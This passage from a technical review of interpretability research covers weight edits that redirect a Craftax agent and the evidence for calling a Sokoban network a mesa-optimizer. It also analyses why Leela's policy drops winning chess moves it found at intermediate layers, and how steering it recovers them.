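During this extra training (fine-tuning), a penalty on the size of the changes discouraged the algorithm from moving the weights far from their original values. The researcher then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only those at the top of the ranking into the original agent. If θ stands for the original weights and θ* for the fine-tuned ones, the edited agent has the weights

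θ + m · (θ* − θ),

where m is 1 for each weight on the shortlist and 0 for all the others.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, made the original agent do as well on the new reward as the fully fine-tuned one. The researcher measured this over 1,000 episodes for each reward. Copying 1 percent of the weights could make an agent hunt cows, craft torches or place stone on water.

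Repeating the fine-tuning for one reward with five different random seeds changed many of the same weights. Chance can't explain this. If each run picked its top 25,000 weights at random from 5 million, the expected number common to all five would be

25,000 × 0.005⁴ ≈ 0.00002.

But some weights might change a lot under any new reward because the agent's actions are sensitive to them. The lists for different rewards overlapped noticeably, and overlapped more for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. To identify weights tied to one task, we would need to know how much more the lists overlap between runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards.

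The researcher also copied the weights for two rewards into the same agent, averaging any that appeared on both lists. The agent then mostly pursued both rewards. This suggests that the changes for different tasks can work in the same network, which would be less likely if each change reorganized the whole network.

### Finding the weights without reading the goal

A small edit to the weights is enough to redirect the agent. But the penalty favored small changes, so the small number of edited weights is only weak evidence that the agent keeps its goals in a few places. The original agent's preferences could still depend on weights throughout the network.

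The toy agent with the copying kernel shows the difference. If we rewarded it for walking to the left of a box instead of the right, fine-tuning could move the 1 in its kernel to the opposite side. Copying the two changed weights into the original agent would fully transfer the new behavior, even though they contain no information about boxes.

In the Craftax study, the researcher labeled sets of weights by the rewards used in training. The researcher called one set relevant to cows because it had changed when the agent was rewarded for killing cows, and confirmed the label by measuring how many rewards for killing cows the edited agent earned. This did not require working out what any of the weights computed, and without their labels the shortlists for cows and coal would just be lists of numbers.

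The researcher considered two explanations for the results. The weights might compute how well each action serves a particular goal, or they might strengthen immediate reactions, such as mining coal whenever it is nearby. The researcher thought long-term planning unlikely and concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and that these reflexes can be at least partly redirected. The experiments on the weights did not settle whether the agent has anything more than this. Each task also needed its own set of changes, so the experiments did not provide a single place to insert any goal one chooses.

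Mini and colleagues could send the maze agent to a place they chose by editing one activation, because they knew which location in the channel corresponded to which part of the maze. In Craftax, by contrast, the researcher could not work out from the first twelve edits how to change the weights for a thirteenth task, and would have to fine-tune the agent again.

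## From a mechanism to a claim about goals and choices

Fine-tuning redirected the Craftax agent but did not show how, or even whether, the agent represents a goal. In Sokoban, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues started with a mechanism they could describe in detail and concluded from it that the network has an objective of its own.

### The Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer

A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that optimizes an objective of its own. Taufeeque and colleagues point out in their conference talk slides that such a network learns its objective, so it might differ from the training reward.

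Researchers at FAR.AI called the replicated network a mesa-optimizer before they had analyzed its kernels. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a post about the network, they presented their work as a first step toward detecting mesa-optimizers automatically and modifying their goals. They used the label in the post's LessWrong version, where they pointed to the network's improvement with extra time. This was a weak basis for the label because a slow rule of thumb could improve in the same way.

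The kernels are a better basis. In the discussion at the end of their paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues write that they have answered yes to the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. ("Agentic" distinguishes this claim from an earlier one about transformers that learn to fit a linear regression to examples in their input.) In the abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels represent part of a transition model, and they don't mention mesa-optimizers.

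Taufeeque and colleagues' argument combines a transition model, a value function and a difference between that value and the training reward. The evidence for the transition model is the best of the three, because researchers can see in the weights how the extension kernels encode the result of a push. The researchers claim to have found only some components of such a model, which is appropriate because a complete one would also have to cover rules such as that the agent can't push two boxes at once.

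The value function is an interpretation of the activations in the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. In a game without chance, the Q function of an agent that plays perfectly satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. A program can find Q by applying this equation again and again, so that value spreads backward from the rewarding states. The backward extension kernels do something similar. Targets supply positive activation, obstacles supply negative activation, and the kernels pass both along the path. The competition between directions then favors the one with the highest activation.

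But activation also spreads forward from the boxes. In a Q function, a push has a high value only if it leads to a reward. The network's encoder, however, activates squares ahead of a box before any path connects them to a target. High activation there means that the box might go that way, but is little evidence of whether doing so would lead to a reward. The activations resemble a Q function more closely once the path segments extending from the box and the target have met.

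Taufeeque and colleagues list other differences themselves. The activations don't seem to correspond to discounted reward, and the competition has built-in biases toward certain directions. In the slides they call what they found "sort of a value function".

### The longer path

A correct value function for Sokoban would depend on the length of a path. Suppose a level has one box, the box needs n pushes to reach its target, and the agent never has to walk around the box to change direction. Each step costs 0.1, and the last one also earns 11 points (1 for the box and 10 for the level). The value of the first push is then

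Q = 11γⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 · (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

With the training discount of 0.97, this gives a return of about 8.5 for a path of 7 pushes and 6.5 for a path of 13. About 1.5 points of the 2-point difference come from receiving the final reward later, and the rest from the penalty for the extra steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network keeps whichever valid path it completes first, without comparing lengths. This is normally hard to distinguish from a preference for short paths, because paths grow one square at a time and short ones are usually complete sooner. So they wrote the unfinished 13-square and 7-square paths into its memory. The network kept the longer path when both lacked two squares, but the shorter one when the longer one lacked three.

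The second result alone would fit a preference for short paths just as well. The pair is informative because one missing square reversed the outcome, although the lengths of the complete paths stayed the same. The first result doesn't quite fit the idea that the first path to connect wins, since both paths had the same distance left to extend. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute it to the longer path reaching the target with higher activation because of the kernels for straight extension. A start with one square missing from the long path and three from the short one would test more directly whether the first path to connect wins.

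From this experiment, they conclude that the values in the path channels don't capture plan length at all, which is a lot to conclude from one level. On very large boards, a plan's activation fades as the plan gets longer, which could act as a crude discount. Writing most of both paths into memory may have removed this effect, because the longer path could not fade if the researchers gave every written square the same activation.

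In ordinary levels, the order in which paths connect has much the same effect as valuing paths by their length. If a path grows by one square from each end in every round, a path of 7 squares connects in about four rounds and one of 13 in about seven. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied, a separately trained network of the same design, took the shorter option when they did not intervene. An observer would say such an agent prefers short paths, and would usually predict its moves correctly.

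Taufeeque and colleagues also think the network likely computes its estimate of future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. Training uses this estimate, but it doesn't select moves. This conjecture is related to their earlier suspicion about probes that predicted the same estimate. If it is right, the network uses information about the length of its plan to predict reward, but not to choose between paths. Someone could test this by activating extra squares in the path channels and checking whether the estimate falls by a similar amount for each added square.

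### Whether this amounts to a goal

There is a fairly good case for calling the network an optimizer. It stores plans that guide its moves, predicts where pushes lead, drops paths that fail and can keep one of two complete paths. It never evaluates a finished plan, because the path it keeps is the one that connected sooner or more strongly. One could object that an optimizer must do this, but breadth-first search also finds the shortest path without scoring any of them. It explores all paths at the same rate and returns the first one to reach the goal.

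This comparison supports the claim that the network searches, but it weakens the claim that the network's objective differs from its reward. If someone gave breadth-first search a long path with only two squares missing, it could also return the long path. The algorithm handles length through the order in which it explores, and supplying most of a path disrupts that order, so the result wouldn't show that the algorithm is indifferent to length. The Sokoban experiment is likewise better evidence of where the network's preference for short paths comes from than of an objective that differs from the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves call the difference benign.

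*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* calls the earlier maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two goals, but says the range of possible goals is too limited to be of much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network has a similar limitation. It can plan for many arrangements of boxes and targets, but all the evidence concerns one kind of outcome, a box on a target.

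A more direct test would change what the network treats as a target. The backward paths start where the encoder and the entity channels mark targets, so a researcher could move one of those marks to an empty square, much as Mini and colleagues moved the cheese signal in the maze. If the network then planned a route to the empty square and pushed a box there, the goal would be a separate part of the network that the planning mechanism can use. If the network no longer formed a working plan, the goal would be harder to separate from that mechanism.

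In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say their research aims to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Their work on the kernels mostly addresses the first question. For the second, they offer an analogy with value functions and one experiment on path length.

### Reading Leela's preferred move at every layer

In Sokoban, the path channels feed the channels that determine the next move. In Leela, more layers follow the attention head that links the third move to the first. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek investigated whether these last steps always preserve a winning move that appears inside the network.

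They used the logit lens to read move probabilities from each layer through the network's own output stage. In Leela this takes some care. Each layer adds the result of an attention step to the activations and rescales them, then does the same with a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately:

h′ = N(αh + attention(h))

h_next = N(αh′ + feedforward(h′))

Here h stands for the activations at the start of the layer, α is a fixed number and N is the rescaling. Activations from the middle of the network haven't yet gone through the later rescalings, so the output stage might decode them incorrectly. To read layer k, the researchers therefore ran the rest of the network with all later attention and feed-forward results set to zero, but kept the rescaling.

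This method has no trained parameters of its own. A decoder trained to reproduce Leela's final output would have been a poor choice, because training would have penalized the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

The moves read from the layers were far from random. In a tournament between the layers, moves read from layer 5 (counting from 0) had a rating of 993, those from layer 10 had 1,082, those from layer 13 had 1,670, and the full network had 2,268. Most of the improvement came after layer 10, and the middle layers play at the level of weak amateurs.

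In one of their examples, the preferred move changes between layers. Black can win by sacrificing a knight on g3 and then giving checkmate with a rook on h6. The sacrifice is the top move at layer 6, with 27 percent. A losing queen check is ahead of it at layers 9 and 10. At layer 12 a premature rook move has 52 percent, so the network would choose that move if it stopped there. The sacrifice leads again at layer 13 and ends with 88 percent.

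### Puzzles that Leela solves and then misses

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They took puzzles from Lichess with nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, which favor positions that are hard without look-ahead. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves in the solution more than 50 percent probability once the earlier moves had been played. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

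A correct move can rank first at an intermediate layer just because it is a capture or a check. Leela's move preferences can be read at 15 points before the final output, and several of the early ones favor such moves. In the forgotten puzzles, 78 percent of the correct moves are captures and 77 percent are checks, so this preference would sometimes pick the right move. Meeting the definition alone therefore doesn't show that Leela worked out the solution.

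To test whether look-ahead was involved, the researchers ran Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. A probe identified that square in up to 79 percent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of solved ones. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9 percent met this criterion.

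The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves it less room to fall. Lowering a move's score by a fixed amount lowers its log odds by the same amount whatever its probability, so a low starting probability doesn't necessarily make the drop in log odds smaller. But in the examples they print, Leela's final output rarely gives even a hopeless move less than 0.2 percent, so a move that starts low probably does have less room to fall. The look-ahead signal might also be weaker in these puzzles.

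They then tested whether the correct move depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at the second-to-last layer. In the attention head L12H12, they cut the link from the third move's square to the first move's square. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other links instead. Also cutting the matching link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 percent. They consider these figures lower bounds because the information may travel by other routes. This is good evidence that look-ahead supports many of the correct moves Leela drops, but it doesn't establish this for all 8,648 puzzles.

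### What the last layer changes

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move leads at the second-to-last layer (%) | 43.7 | 76.7 |
| Median probability of the correct move, second-to-last layer (%) | 26.2 | 46.9 |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output (%) | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Average estimated chance of winning, before the move (%) | 21.6 | 63.0 |
| Average estimated chance of winning, after the correct move (%) | 75.6 | 88.6 |

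The correct move leads in 43.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles before the last layer's attention step and in 63.4 percent after it. The share falls to zero after the feed-forward step because the researchers chose only puzzles that Leela gets wrong, so we can't infer that this step usually makes Leela's play worse.

The solved puzzles suggest the opposite. The second-to-last layer gets 23.3 percent of them wrong, about 5,500 puzzles, and the last layer corrects them all. The last layer also changes a right move to a wrong one in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. So even on tactical puzzles it corrects more moves than it spoils, and in complete games it adds about 600 rating points.

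The researchers also checked whether the training targets had favored the wrong moves. Leela's policy learns to match the results of a tree search, so they ran that search on every forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's visits went to the correct move. Training would therefore have favored the solution if such positions had come up. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never came up, and that the network applies a preference that works well in the games it learned from.

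Leela's second output, which estimates who is winning, gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after Leela's chosen move in 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles. This does not establish that the network recognized the better move in the original position, because the researchers played each move on the board before taking the estimate, so Leela had one move less to look ahead. In the original position, the output puts the chance of winning at only 21.6 percent on average, lower than the chance of losing.

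This low estimate is consistent with Leela's own move probabilities. If V is the chance of winning and p(m) the probability of move m, the two outputs agree when

V(position) = Σ p(m) · V(position after m).

In the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averages 23.0 percent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6. The correct move has an average probability of 16.9 percent and contributes 12.8 points, more than half of the total. Both outputs are therefore too low for the winning move until it is on the board, so the 97.0 percent doesn't mean that one part of the network detected the win while another part did not use it.

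### Steering Leela away from safe play

In 68.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move, although 87.3 percent of the solutions involve a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used parts of the hand-written scoring formula in an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king and the opponent's threats. For a feature c, they calculated the average change that a layer's move probabilities would produce:

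Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

For example, suppose a quiet move raises safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a Δc of 14 − 12 = 2, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a Δc of 18 − 4 = 14. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the earlier layers favored attacking moves and the late layers shifted toward safe ones.

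The researchers then calculated which change in the activations would most increase the final Δc, and averaged it over positions and squares to get a single direction v with a length of 1. They steered the network by changing the activations at every square:

h_new = h + s · L · v

L is the typical length of the activation vector at that layer and s is the strength. The best setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles used the direction for reducing the opponent's threats, at layer 13, with s = −0.5, which makes Leela give less priority to those threats. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 88.6 to 92.5 percent, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly missed. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were also in the general set.

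It is hard to tell from this whether a preference for safety caused the errors. The puzzles have aggressive solutions, so a push toward aggressive moves should solve many of them regardless of why Leela missed them. The experiment on the maze agent's "up" channel had the same weakness. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The last layer had no earlier correct move to override in those puzzles, so the edit must do more than remove an override. The edit is also large, with half the length of a typical activation vector.

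Sandmann and colleagues found that random directions of the same length helped much less, but this is a weak test because they calculated v specifically to change Leela's moves. Directions for other chess features are a better comparison. Some of these helped too, but when the researchers selected the best feature using half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, a safety feature was best in all 200 random splits. They also tested whether the safety features merely identify captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that identified such moves better tended to recover more puzzles, but three of the four safety features recovered more than this relationship predicted.

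The most informative check steered the network at layer 2 instead, toward moves that expose the opponent's king. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in the move's log odds appeared in the last layer. If steering had promoted aggressive moves from the start, the gain should have appeared earlier. This supports the view that the edit weakens what the last layer does.

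Together, the results make it likely that a preference for safety contributes to many of the errors, but they don't establish it as the cause in 71.7 percent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements the preference. A narrower test would remove only what the last feed-forward step contributes along the safety direction and include positions where the safe move is correct. Puzzles contain few such positions, so the 129 losses probably understate the harm the edit would do in real games.

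Leela normally plays with a search program, which corrects most of these errors. The engine finds the right move in 53.7 percent of forgotten puzzles when it can evaluate 8 positions, and in 99.1 percent when it can evaluate 2,048. The policy network makes these errors, which mainly slow the complete engine down.

### Testing which mechanism decides

The forgotten puzzles expose a gap in the original evidence for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so in their data the look-ahead solution always matched the chosen move. They could show that look-ahead influences Leela's choice, but not how often something else overrides it. To measure that, researchers have to include positions where the look-ahead solution differs from the chosen move.

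In Sokoban, the labeling method makes such disagreements hard to notice. Taufeeque and colleagues identified path channels by how well they matched the agent's later moves, so a channel that held plans the agent regularly rejected would have matched poorly and might have gone unlabeled. Their edits to the box channels usually changed the next move as intended. This is direct evidence that the channels influence behavior, but the researchers imposed those plans. To test the network's own plans, one could find the strongest direction at each box's square on ordinary levels and count how often the agent pushes the box another way. The exceptions would show where another mechanism, perhaps in the unlabeled channels, determines the move.

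The maze agent is the simplest case. The channels that track the cheese can mark its position correctly while the agent walks to the corner, so we can't predict where the agent will go just by finding a representation of the cheese. Mini and colleagues showed that changing these channels can change the agent's choice at a fork, but they didn't show what determines that choice in an unedited run. A first step would be to compare how strongly the channels mark the cheese in mazes where the agent goes to it and in similar mazes where it doesn't. If the signal is equally strong in both, the decision must depend on other channels or on later layers, and we would examine their weights next.
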